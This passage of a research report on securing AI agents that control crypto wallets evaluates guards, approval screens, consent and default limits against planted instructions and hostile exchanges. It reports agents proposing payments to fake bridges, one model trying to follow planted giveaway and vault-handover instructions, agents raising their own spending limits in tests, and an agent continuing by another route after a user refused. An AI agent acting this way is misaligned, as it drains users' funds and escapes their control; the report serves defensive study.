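Ghosh built a test blockchain with honest and hostile exchanges and ran 260 scripted scenarios on it. The scenarios covered 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of harmless task, each in ten versions with different amounts. An attack counted as harmful if, without any defence, it moved more than $1 to attackers or to an address nobody controls, or took ownership of the user's vault. This definition doesn't depend on the guard's policy.

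| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios completed | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 140 | 120 of 120 | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and value policy, without post-conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing without payment checks on-chain | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 of 140 (93.6%) | 117 of 120 (97.5%) | $42,000 |

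In 50 of the harmful scenarios, the attacker changed something between the check and execution. Simulation missed all 50 because the state it had accurately described no longer existed. The allowlist missed 40. In the other ten, an exchange's owner swapped its code, and the allowlist stopped the attack only because that exchange wasn't on the list. With Proof-Gated Signing, the attackers gained nothing in any of the 50.

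In 30 of these, the account would have ended up with too little, so it cancelled the batch. Ten others involved a payment in a token whose owner raised the transfer fee after the check. The account sent exactly the simulated amount, but the payee received only 10 to 70 per cent of it, so checking the account's own balance did not reveal the shortfall. The account cancelled these payments only because it also checked what the payee had received. An audit of an earlier version had found that the guard credited the intended payment rather than the amount received, so Ghosh added both the correction and this attack.

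In the last ten, the attacker read the post-conditions in the public queue and tried to move the price exactly as far as they allowed. The exchange's 0.3 per cent fee, charged on both the attacker's purchase and sale, made this unprofitable every time. Without the guard, the same attacker took between $13,300 and $32,300 per trade. In a shallower pool, or one with a lower fee, an attacker might take up to roughly 1 per cent of what the account should receive. The tolerance in the fifth step therefore affects security as well as convenience.

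A correct minimum output would have stopped the ordinary sandwich attacks too, but in those scenarios the misled agent had set it to zero. Because the guard sets its own bounds, it could let through all ten harmless swaps that also had a minimum of zero. A minimum output also can't catch a small transfer to the attacker hidden in the same batch, or a change in who owns a vault.

Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios, so the 93.6 per cent does not estimate how well the guard would do against real attackers. The test pools were simple, the reference prices never moved, and the tests did not replay actual thefts. A second run of all 1,300 combinations of scenario and defence gave identical results, which rules out random variation in the software, but the choice of attacks could still be biased. The breakdown by type of attack is more useful than the total because it links each success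 to a particular check.

### What the checks cost honest users

The median harmless batch used 89,900 units of gas without the guard and 131,000 with it. The median increase of about 41,000 units comes mostly from reading balances before and after the batch. With ether at $2,500, the extra gas costs $0.10 at a gas price of 1 gwei and $1.03 at 10 gwei. This hardly matters for a treasury, but on a 100 USDC trade a dollar adds a cost of 1 per cent. The guard's decision took a median of 0.16 seconds on a local machine.

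The three harmless scenarios that failed were swaps of $100,000 to $117,000 in a shallow pool. They would have cost 2.2 to 2.6 per cent, less than the rule's 3 per cent limit. But the guard calculates with the worst prices in its range, which lowers the effective limit to about 2.05 per cent for a swap of $100,000. A user can widen *s* to allow such trades, though this also lets a dishonest exchange take more from each one.

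The budget also stops honest agents, because it counts ordinary trading fees as losses. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 random harmless transactions each, and 183 of the 200 passed. The budget blocked nine, in three of the five sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions. The loss rule blocked four large swaps, and the remaining four were faulty requests to withdraw more than the account held.

In these sessions, the software moved each pool's price back to the guard's reference after every transaction. Without this reset, only 155 of the 200 passed, because the pools' prices moved away from the reference and honest trades began to look like losses. A guard with an outdated price feed would have the same problem in a fast-moving market, and might block the agent from selling when the user most wanted to sell.

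### A second model as reviewer

Ghosh also had Claude Opus 5.5 review 60 harmful and 60 harmless scenarios from the suite. The model read the user's task and the decoded calls, with labels for known addresses, and answered allow or deny. In a second round, it also received the simulated effects. The table shows how many out of five attacks each defence prevented.

| Attack | Allowlist | Model | Model with simulation | Simulation and value policy | Proof-Gated Signing |
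|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the attacker instead of the payee | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Fake exchange with honest-looking quotes | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sandwich attack | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Exchange whose code changes after the check | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Token fee raised before a sale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Deposit into a fake bridge | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Many small losses within policy | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

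A bridge is a service that moves tokens between blockchains. The model approved every deposit into the fake bridge because the calls looked just like calls to a real one.

The model prevented 58.3 per cent of the 60 attacks both with and without the simulation, compared with 93.3 per cent for Proof-Gated Signing. The simulation did change which attacks the model caught. It exposed the fake exchange, and it raised the share of harmless trades the model approved from 85 to 98 per cent. But it also led the model to approve all five attacks in which the exchange's code was about to change, up from two without the simulation. The simulation was accurate when it ran, but the attacker replaced the code afterwards.

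Five cases per attack on one model are weak evidence for the size of this effect, but the mechanism is plausible and would also apply to a person reading a wallet's preview. An operator who gives a reviewer a simulation should at least say how old it is and whether the contract's owner can change the code.

The model did better than the simulation on sandwich attacks. It rejected a large swap for having no minimum output, before anyone had attacked. There is good reason to use both a reviewer and the guard, because the reviewer can reject a trade for being risky while the guard checks only its effects. But the reviewer must only be able to refuse transactions, never to override the guard.

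### Live agents

In another 20 episodes, language models operated the wallet themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller model, Claude Haiku, each carried out ten tasks, six of which contained planted instructions. Both ignored a false invoice and an advertisement for a fake exchange. Opus also declined a fake token giveaway and a request to hand over ownership of the vault. Haiku, by its own account, tried to follow both, but a safety filter in the software that ran it blocked the calls before the guard received a proposal.

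Both models proposed the deposit into the fake bridge, and the guard rejected it each time. No other harmful proposals reached the guard, so these episodes provide more evidence about the models than about the guard. The agents ran on a test network, and Ghosh had told them so, which may have made them more careful than they would be with real money. Haiku made two other faulty proposals, including a swap without the necessary approval, and the guard rejected both because they failed in simulation.

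### What the guard leaves open

In all nine attacks that succeeded against Proof-Gated Signing, a dishonest exchange paid 98.5 per cent of a fair price, and the misled agent traded there 20 to 30 times. Each swap lost about 1.8 per cent including the trading fee, which was well within the rule. The session budget limited the attacker's gain to between $4,530 and $4,760, whereas an unguarded wallet lost between $5,700 and $10,800. In a tenth version of the attack, the first swap already cost too much, so the guard blocked it.

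No check on single transactions can stop such a drain without also refusing honest trades at the same cost. The allowlist stopped this one only because the exchange was not listed, and an attacker could do the same through a listed exchange. A lower budget reduces the loss, and a budget that carries over between sessions stops an attacker from draining the full amount again in each session. Ghosh suggests scaling the budget with trading volume or measuring losses against the expected cost of each trade. With the second method, swaps that each cost 1.8 per cent, where 0.3 is normal, would use up the budget much faster than honest trading.

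The guard tracks only assets that have a price and a readable balance. It blocks transfers of unpriced tokens, which is safe but prevents an agent from buying newly launched ones. Its calculations leave out collectibles and some deposits in lending contracts. Token permits and other messages signed off-chain never pass through the smart account's checked call, so they need a separate check. When a contract forwards ether to someone else during the batch, the guard checks in the simulation that the recipient is an approved payee, but the account doesn't check again at execution.

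A real bridge takes tokens and gives nothing back on the same network, so the guard refuses it along with the fake one. The user therefore has to list the bridges the agent may use, and the protection then depends on that list being right. An attacker can also make honest trades fail repeatedly by moving the price past the bounds, which costs the user a fee each time, though the attacker gains none of the money.

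The proof covers whatever policy the user or operator chose, including a bad one. If someone enters 30 per cent for *s* instead of 3, the solver will prove that every trade loses no more than 30 per cent plus the fixed amount. The guard also relies on an outside price feed. If the feed lists RED at twice the market price, a swap that loses half the user's money will look fair.

A dishonest operator who runs the guard can bypass the user's policy. The account enforces whatever post-conditions arrive with a batch but has no copy of the policy to compare them with, so the operator can send a batch with conditions that permit anything, and the account will execute it. In Ghosh's test wallet, the same key could also call an ordinary execution function that applied no conditions. Proof-Gated Signing limits the operator only if somebody else runs the guard, or if the account's code rejects unguarded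 calls and enforces caps that the operator can't change.

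## How users give, change and withdraw consent

Proof-Gated Signing will enforce a loss limit of 30 per cent as strictly as one of 3 per cent, so somebody has to check that the limit is the one the user wanted. Consent takes four steps. The user says what they want, a person or program turns that into rules that code can enforce, the user approves those rules, and the user later changes or revokes them. A mistake at any step can leave the code enforcing something the user never agreed to.

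### From a sentence to a rule

Suppose the user in the running example writes, "Trade RED and BLUE this week. Spend up to 100 USDC a day, keep 300 back, and don't buy after a sudden jump." Each part of this instruction must be translated into a rule that software can enforce.

| What the user wrote | A rule that code can enforce | What the sentence left open |
|---|---|---|
| "Trade RED and BLUE" | Only swaps between USDC and two token addresses | Whether borrowing to buy RED counts as trading |
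| "this week" | An end time | Seven days from now, or until Sunday |
| "up to 100 USDC a day" | A rolling 24-hour cap | A calendar day, or any 24 hours |
| "keep 300 back" | No swap may leave less than 300 USDC | Whether RED worth 300 USDC would do instead |
| "don't buy after a sudden jump" | No purchase if the price rose more than 10 per cent in an hour | What counts as sudden, and whose price to use |

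Someone has to decide every entry in the last column, and users who simply asked their DX Terminal Pro agents to pick winners left even more undecided. If a language model makes these decisions without telling the user, the user has agreed only to the sentence, not to the resulting rules.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) turn a written policy into rules that a gate checks before each of an agent's actions, and they measure how often this translation goes wrong.

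1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools it should govern. It does this five times, and a rule needs a majority of the runs to survive.
3. Ordinary code compares each candidate rule with the published descriptions of the tools, and repairs or rejects rules that cannot work.
4. The compiler writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

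A person has to prepare the list of conditions in advance. The list for three kinds of customer service had 34 entries. A user's wish cannot become a rule if it matches no entry, so "don't buy after a sudden jump" would be left out unless the list already had a condition for price jumps.

The form of a rule also determines what happens when information is missing. NOMOS has prohibitions, which block an action while a condition is true, and preconditions, which block it until a condition is true. If the gate lacks the relevant fact, a precondition blocks the action, but a prohibition lets it through. "Pay only recipients the user has named" is therefore a safer rule than "don't pay suspicious recipients".

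The third step repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the 79 candidate rules for an airline and 13 per cent of the 53 for a retailer. One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two authentication tools, so no customer could have been authenticated. A trading agent would have the same problem if a rule to "check the price before doing anything" also blocked the price check.

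A rule can pass all these checks and still do the opposite of what its author intended. One telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that banned requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations that an agent without the gate had handled successfully. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in them. A user could test a new trading rule the same way on last month's trades.

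With the finished rules in place, the share of consequential actions that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline agent and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the retailer's agent. These rates cover only the clauses that the researchers had encoded for scoring. The airline agent also took fewer consequential actions, 116 instead of 353, but it became more likely to succeed at the same task on several attempts in a row, so the gate did not simply stop it from working.

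The banking tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test FORGE, are closer to crypto payments. The gate cut the attackers' success rate from 46.5 per cent to zero, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 79.2 to 70.8 per cent. But in 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent sent a planted payment to somebody the user had paid before. The user had not asked for any of these payments, but the gate let them through because the policy allowed known payees.

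Yu and colleagues also tested Progent, which uses a language model to write new rules for each request. Attacks succeeded against it in 5.6 per cent of runs, and 12 of the 16 successes came from two requests, one of them "pay the bill, like last month". Neither request named the recipient's account, so rules written from the request couldn't specify it. NOMOS blocked those attacks with a standing rule about known payees, but that rule also blocked payment of one legitimate bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. When a request leaves out the recipient, someone other than the agent has to confirm who should be paid.

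### What an approval screen has to say

The user should therefore approve the rules, and the screen has to describe what those rules allow. The coffee permit shows how a list of correct fields can mislead. The list would give the spender as Bean & Byte, the amount as 25 USDC, the network as Base and the deadline as Friday. A truthful sentence would be "Whoever controls Bean & Byte's key can send up to 25 USDC from your account to any address, until you revoke this."

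Anyone holding the signed permit can submit it, but only the named spender can then withdraw the money, and the user can cancel the allowance. A blunter version, "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever", would therefore be wrong about who can move the money and for how long. It would alarm more people, but users learn to discount a screen's warnings when they are exaggerated.

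A wallet can write such a sentence without a language model, because Closure, the checker by You and colleagues, already works out the necessary facts from the contract's code. The agent or the shop, by contrast, might describe the payment in its own favour.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) argues that the danger in approving an action may lie in earlier steps. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the file. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine. The paper's approval screen quotes the user's original instruction, shows the exact action as recorded by a trusted monitor, states the combined effect of the steps in one sentence, and links that sentence to the events that support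 it.

The approval must also apply only to what the user saw. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn and colleagues tie the approval to a hash of the whole transaction, including the recipient's account. The payment system recomputes the hash before it pays. If someone has swapped the account number, the hashes differ and the approval no longer counts.

### How ERC-7730 describes a transaction

EIP-712, the standard behind the typed messages in earlier sections, has for years let wallets show labelled amounts and addresses instead of only raw data. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) calls this a step forward but not enough.

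*ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024), a draft standard, adds a separate file that specifies how the wallet should present a particular contract's calls and messages. The wallet can then show 25,000,000 as "25 USDC" and add a statement of intent. According to the ethereum.org guide *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, wallets fetch the file from a registry when the user signs, so developers can describe an existing contract without changing it.

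The result is accurate only if the file is. If the file's author labels the coffee permit's deadline "Valid until", the user will see a readable sentence that gives the same false impression as before. "Last day to activate this allowance" would be accurate.

A threshold copied from sample code can mislead users about the size of an allowance. A sample published by the hardware-wallet maker Ledger displays "Unlimited" for amounts above 4,294,967,295 of a token's smallest units. That is about 4,295 USDC, but only a few billionths of one token for a token with eighteen decimal places. A developer who copied the sample unchanged for such a token would label nearly every allowance unlimited.

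Someone also has to confirm that the file is trustworthy. In the forum discussion *EIP-7730*, one participant argued that trust should come from signed attestations, which their issuers can revoke on the blockchain, and that a wallet should show a translation only if its file has a valid attestation. Another replied that wallets also need a separate status for descriptions removed as malicious. Otherwise, users can't tell a contract that nobody has described yet from one exposed as a fraud.

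### What users understand when they sign

Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users. When signing, 78 per cent checked the amount and 71 per cent checked the recipient's address, but few looked at the expiry time. Respondents rated deadlines among the easiest parts of a request to understand, although the deadline is the most misleading part of a permit.

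The researchers then showed 30 people eight simulated signing requests. Forty per cent would have signed a phishing message, 43 per cent a request from a suspicious contract, and only 23 per cent a transfer through a bridge. Participants rated an unlimited allowance the riskiest request, at 4.33 out of 5, yet 40 per cent would have signed it. No real money was at stake, which may have made people less careful.

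In a larger test with 128 people, plain-language explanations with risk cues helped participants identify risky signatures and reduced their mental workload compared with an ordinary wallet screen.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much each kind of information helps. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an agent doing office work. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
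|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Stating the consequence probably helped further, but the evidence is weak. The adjusted difference between the last two rows was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

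Even with the best screen, people who had just practised and were looking at nothing else let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues used their monitor as a gate that blocked actions without asking anyone. It reduced one agent's unsafe actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100. The two experiments used different cases, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but together they support having code refuse the unsafe actions it can recognise and asking the user only about the rest.

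### How often to ask

A user can approve each transaction, only those above a set amount, or a standing limit. An agent might, for example, make five swaps of 20 USDC a day, or 35 swaps a week.

| What needs approval | Prompts in the week | What a manipulated agent can do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Every swap | 35 | Nothing |
| Swaps above 50 USDC | None | Make any number of smaller swaps, unless a cap also limits the total |
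| A standing limit of 100 USDC a day | One, at the start | Make permitted swaps worth up to 100 USDC a day |

Reading the 35 prompts would take about 19 minutes, at 33 seconds each. The larger burden is that they arrive whenever the agent tries to trade, including at night, and that almost all of them are for harmless trades. Requiring approval only above a set amount removes most of the prompts but, like a per-transaction cap, does not limit total spending.

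OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase, according to *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026). Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear because an agent that needs approval for each purchase does little more than speed up checkout.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of controlling an AI agent's actions. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. For the second group, a language model decided which actions needed approval. The third group wrote its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

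| | Approve every action | A model decides when to ask | The user's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts for unrequested actions that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules were the worst protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then said yes more often than anyone else. For example, when asked about an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass, 61 per cent approved it, compared with 32 per cent of those who had to approve every action. They may have taken the prompt as a sign that their rules were working, but the study doesn't establish the reason.

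Assignment in this comparison wasn't fully random, because Yan put all the late recruits in the group with its own rules. The difference between that group and the model's group was also not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The comparison is weak evidence against a cap of 100 USDC, because participants could not enter an amount and could only allow spending, ban it or be asked about it. A numerical cap makes the decision in advance, which most of these rules failed to do.

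### Approval fatigue and AESP

Frequent prompts also change how people answer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and the user's review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than trust. Ten approvals in a row may therefore be a poor reason for a wallet to offer a higher spending limit.

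*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment system designed around when to ask the owner for approval. A request goes through automatically if it passes eight checks, including checks on the amount, the recipient and the budget. Any other request goes to the owner, who by default has 30 minutes to respond. Larger budgets require a fingerprint or face scan.

Wang hasn't measured how much delay or work this causes. The software passes 208 functional tests, but a median delay below 200 milliseconds and at most 5 per cent of legitimate requests blocked or sent to the owner are only targets. The delay target covers only the software's checks and cryptography, so a swap can meet it even if the owner takes 20 minutes to approve, by which time the intended price may no longer be available.

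Another target is to block at least 90 per cent of unauthorised requests automatically. This is hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, which can only approve a request or send it to the owner. Every forbidden request therefore becomes a prompt for the owner, and a manipulated agent can keep producing them. Wang gives the example of 50 requests in 30 minutes and acknowledges that AESP does not limit their number. A safer design would automatically refuse most forbidden requests, such as payments that break the reserve, and cap how many of the others can reach the owner each day.

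### A one-time exception or a higher limit

Sometimes the user wants to exceed the limit. Blackburn and colleagues describe a company whose purchasing agent may pay approved suppliers of cloud services up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. When the agent receives a $50,000 invoice from a new supplier, it may prepare the payment but not make it. The finance director and a second manager approve the exact transaction, the system checks the rules again, and the payment goes out. The agent's own limits stay the same, so the $5,000 maximum still applies to its next invoice.

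If the director had instead raised the agent's limit to $50,000, the invoice would still have been paid, but the agent could then have paid other invoices of that size without anyone reviewing them. The example comes from a company's description of its own product and includes no test results, but the distinction applies to any wallet.

In the running example, suppose the user wants one extra purchase of 200 USDC on the third day. To allow this exception, they sign a delegation for one swap that fixes the token, recipient, amount and minimum received, and expires after an hour. The 300 USDC reserve still applies, so a truthful screen would show that the week's total stays at 700 USDC and the extra purchase leaves less for the last days.

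If the user instead raises the daily cap to 200 USDC and forgets to lower it, the agent can spend 100 USDC on each of the first two days, 200 on each of the next two and 100 on the fifth. The reserve rule then stops it at a total of 700 USDC, but the user has not seen or approved any of the extra purchases.

NOMOS treats every confirmation as a single-use exception. An attempt to act uses up the user's approval even if it fails, so a retry needs a new one. This stops an agent from gradually departing from what the user approved by altering each retry. But repeated requests for approval can be tiresome. In one replay of conversations that had gone well, the gate would have refused five of the six calls to one tool, mainly because the earlier approval was already used up.

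Lowering a limit can also fail. When an AESP agent has several policies, a request needs to satisfy only one of them. If a user adds a policy that limits payments to 50 USDC but doesn't delete the old one that allows 100 USDC, the agent can still spend up to 100 USDC per payment.

### Approval that the agent cannot supply

An approval is evidence of what the user wants only if the agent can't produce it. The first section's definition of a structural limit covers every possible output *o* of the model. If the model can also give the approval, that approval is part of *o*, and the real limit is the highest amount the model can approve. *AI Agents Bypassed Spending Limits* (Jungco, 2026) reports that agents raised their own spending limits in controlled tests that autumn.

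AESP requires the owner to sign each approval and each policy change with a key on their own device. The agent can ask for a higher budget but can't grant it. This protection depends on the agent having no direct access to the signing functions, which Wang states as an assumption. NOMOS likewise accepts a confirmation only from the user's own messages. An agent's claim that "the user has approved this" has no effect, whether the agent made it up or read it somewhere.

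The user's approval must be independent of the operator. If the wallet service relies on the operator's server to report that the user has agreed, a dishonest operator can report consent the user never gave. It is safer for the account contract to check the user's signature. The user's device should also generate the approval text from the transaction it signs. Otherwise, the operator can display one payment and submit another.

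An independent approver can still be wrong. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't protect a properly authorised person who believes a false invoice.

### Why revocation can arrive too late

Users usually withdraw consent after something has gone wrong. By then, the agent may have used its original permission to create others that remain valid even if the user revokes the original.

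| What the user cancels | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | Nothing for certain | Everything the agent's permissions allow |
| A session key or delegation | New calls by the agent with that permission | Withdrawals under allowances, and payments already signed |
| An allowance | Further withdrawals by that spender | Withdrawals by other spenders, and new allowances if the agent can still grant them |
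| A signed payment | That payment, if the token supports cancellation and it hasn't settled | Everything else |
| The agent's access to a signing service | New signatures | Every transaction the service has already signed |

Wang makes the same point about AESP's freeze, which blocks new signatures but can't recall signed transactions, allowances or money already in escrow. Emergency stops, covered in the next section, share this limit. With a smart account, the user can remove the agent's key and clear known allowances in a single transaction, so the agent can't grant a new allowance in between.

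Revoking an allowance also takes a transaction, and a thief who sees it in the public queue can offer a higher tip and withdraw the money first. Reducing an allowance carries a similar risk. If the user changes a spender's allowance from 100 to 50 USDC, the spender can withdraw 100 just before the change takes effect and another 50 afterwards, for a total of 150. The user can avoid this by setting the allowance to zero, checking whether any money has left, and only then granting the 50.

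Spending caps and expiry dates make slow revocation tolerable. If the user takes ten hours to notice a problem, a rolling cap limits the loss in that time to 100 USDC, provided it covers every way funds can leave the account. An expiry date ends the permission even if the user never notices the problem.

Users also need a way to turn a refusal into a lasting rule. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still keeping to the limits they had set. When a user refuses a payment to an address, the wallet can offer to block that address so that the agent can't try again through another tool.

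### Legal consent and who bears the loss

Whether a preset limit counts as legal consent depends on the country and on who carries out the payment. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it, but the payer can consent to a series of payments and later withdraw that consent for future ones. A standing limit could plausibly count as consent to a series. It fits less well with the EU's authentication rules because, as Blackburn and colleagues note, these link the authentication code to a specific amount and payee, and a limit such as "up to 100 USDC a day" specifies neither.

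In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers. This protection generally does not cover transfers by a person whom the consumer gave the means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer use the account. The rule predates AI agents, and how it applies to them is unsettled. If this exception covers an agent's operator, a user who hands over access may have to bear losses from transfers made before they notify the bank.

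Both sets of rules put duties on banks and payment companies, so a user whose own smart account pays an exchange contract may have no such company to ask for a refund.

Even with a payment company involved, the law is least clear when every payment was authorised but the result was still wrong. Wagman imagines an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. Existing dispute procedures may offer some remedy, but Wagman finds no rule for assigning responsibility among the user who gave the instruction, the company whose model misread it, the merchant and the payment provider.

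Signed mandates are mainly useful as evidence. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains that AP2's records can show what information each party saw, but don't help when an agent buys something the user didn't approve. A record of the approval screen could still matter in a dispute. If the screen showed "deadline: Friday" and the money left the following month, the user has a much better argument than if it had shown "until you revoke this".

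Wagman, a Harvard fellow and the founder of Integria AI, proposes settling liability in advance, for example by assigning each loss to whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Card payments offer a precedent, since the party that had not adopted chip technology became liable for certain losses from counterfeit cards. Under such a rule, an operator who typed 1,000 where the user had said 100 would pay for the mistake, and a wallet company would pay if its screen hid a lasting allowance. The user would probably bear an ordinary trading loss within limits they had understood and approved. A court could order any of these parties to pay compensation, but it could not reverse the transfer on the blockchain.

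## Default settings, upgrades and stopping an agent safely

If the law assigns a loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, that will often be the developer who chose the default settings, because those settings apply to every user who doesn't change them. *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (2022) found that 60 per cent of token approvals on Ethereum were unlimited and that only 0.2 per cent of user behaviour followed good practice. Carelessness explains only part of this, because just 10 per cent of the 31 applications and wallets in the study explained the risk and 16 per cent gave users any way to reduce it. Unlimited approvals have remained common. *WalletProbe* counted 1,146,213 of them on Ethereum in the year to April 2025, more than 3,000 a day.

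### Safer starting values

An empty setting should mean that the agent may do nothing. A user who forgets to fill in a field then sees a refused trade instead of a missing balance. In FluxaPay's *Spend Limit (per agent)*, by contrast, a monthly limit of 0 disables the cap, so a user who types 0 to stop an agent gives it unlimited spending.

Starknet Agentic's *Agent Account* describes a smart account for agents on Starknet, a network that settles on Ethereum. Setting a session key's permitted contract to zero lets the key call any contract, and setting its token to zero removes its spending limit. The sample code sets the contract to zero and caps spending at 1,000 STRK per day. The policy can cover only one token, so the key could apparently send any other token out of the account.

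Allowances should cover only the next trade. You and colleagues show that an exact approval leaves nothing to withdraw after the purchase. The argument for unlimited allowances is that they avoid repeated approval fees. An approval uses roughly 46,000 units of gas, so at 12 gwei per unit and $2,500 per ether, a separate approval for each of 35 weekly swaps adds about $48.

MetaMask says its swap feature defaults to unlimited allowances to save users gas, and to limited ones on networks where gas is cheaper. It also says that the allowances go only to its own contract and that breaches at the exchanges behind the feature have not affected its users. That record supports trusting MetaMask's contract, but it doesn't justify unlimited allowances in general. Gas costs are also becoming a weaker reason for them. According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, its new wallet for agents combines the approval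 and the trade in one call where the network and account support it. Otherwise, the wallet sends them separately, and the allowance can remain in place if the trade fails.

A short expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. Abba Baba, which makes escrow software for agents, cut the default life of its session keys from 24 hours to one hour. A key stolen at a random moment has half its life left on average, so the change cuts the average time a thief can use it from 12 hours to 30 minutes. The company also capped each key's network fees at 0.01 ether, or $25 at $2,500 per ether. Developers can override both values for longer jobs.

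Renewing a key every hour can create a worse risk by exposing the owner's main key, which has no restrictions. Abba Baba intends the main key to stay in a vault, but its sample code for creating session keys reads it from an environment variable, which the company itself names as a likely source of leaks. An agent that renews its own keys this way needs the main key on the operator's server. It is safer for the user to sign several short-lived permissions in advance with staggered start times, like the daily delegations in the running example.

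By default, an agent should also be unable to delegate its authority, because planted text can mislead each additional agent. In the Starknet account, only the owner can register a session key. Keeping a small balance, as TON recommends for its agent wallets, limits the loss even if every rule fails.

### What current wallets do without configuration

| Product | What applies if the user sets nothing | What it takes to loosen it |
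|---|---|---|
| Circle agent wallet | 100 USDC per month | A code sent to the user's email address |
| MetaMask Agent Wallet | Guard Mode, if setup runs without prompts | The user's approval through a second channel |
| Abba Baba session key | One hour and 0.01 ether in fees | Different values in the developer's code |
| Fireblocks x402 agent | No cap, so the vault's balance is the limit | A larger deposit |

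Coinbase promises per-session limits for its agent wallet, but its overview gives no default figure. Cobo fixes the spending limits once the user activates an agreement with the agent, so nobody can raise them under that agreement.

Circle's default would let the agent in the running example trade on the first day and then block its USDC purchases until the monthly limit renews. That is inconvenient, but it makes the user choose a limit. To change a limit later, the user has to reset the old one first, and until the new one is set, the wallet falls back to 100 USDC per month or to whichever other cap still applies. Changing an address list is less safe. The user has to reset the list and enter it again, and until then the agent can apparently call any contract, so the user should stop the agent before editing the list.

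Circle's caps don't apply on test networks, so a successful rehearsal there is no evidence that they work. The user can test a cap on the real network by setting it to 1 USDC per payment and asking the agent to send 2 USDC to another address the user owns. The cap should block the payment, but if it fails, the user still has the money. Repeating the test with an approval, which lets another address withdraw funds, would check the other way money can leave the wallet.

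MetaMask's *Trading modes* describes a choice between Guard Mode, which has allowlists and a rolling 24-hour limit, and Beast Mode, which has neither but still holds transactions that MetaMask's scanner flags as malicious or risky. Switching to Beast Mode needs the user's approval, while switching back takes effect immediately. The initial choice is less protected, because MetaMask tells agents to ask the user which mode to select during setup but mentions no approval step. A misled agent could apparently select Beast Mode for a new wallet. The 24-hour limit has no default amount either. According to MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, the wallet asks for the amount at the first transaction, and signed messages such as those for Permit2 don't count toward the limit.

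### Changing the code above a limit

A spending limit in an account contract works only while the code that enforces it stays in place. Many smart accounts keep their money and data in one contract, called a proxy, and run code from another through "delegatecall". Anyone who can change the address of that code can remove the daily cap without changing the agent's permission. An administrator key often has this power. Many accounts also accept add-on contracts called modules. A module authorized to act for the account can send USDC without using the session key, so the key's rules never run.

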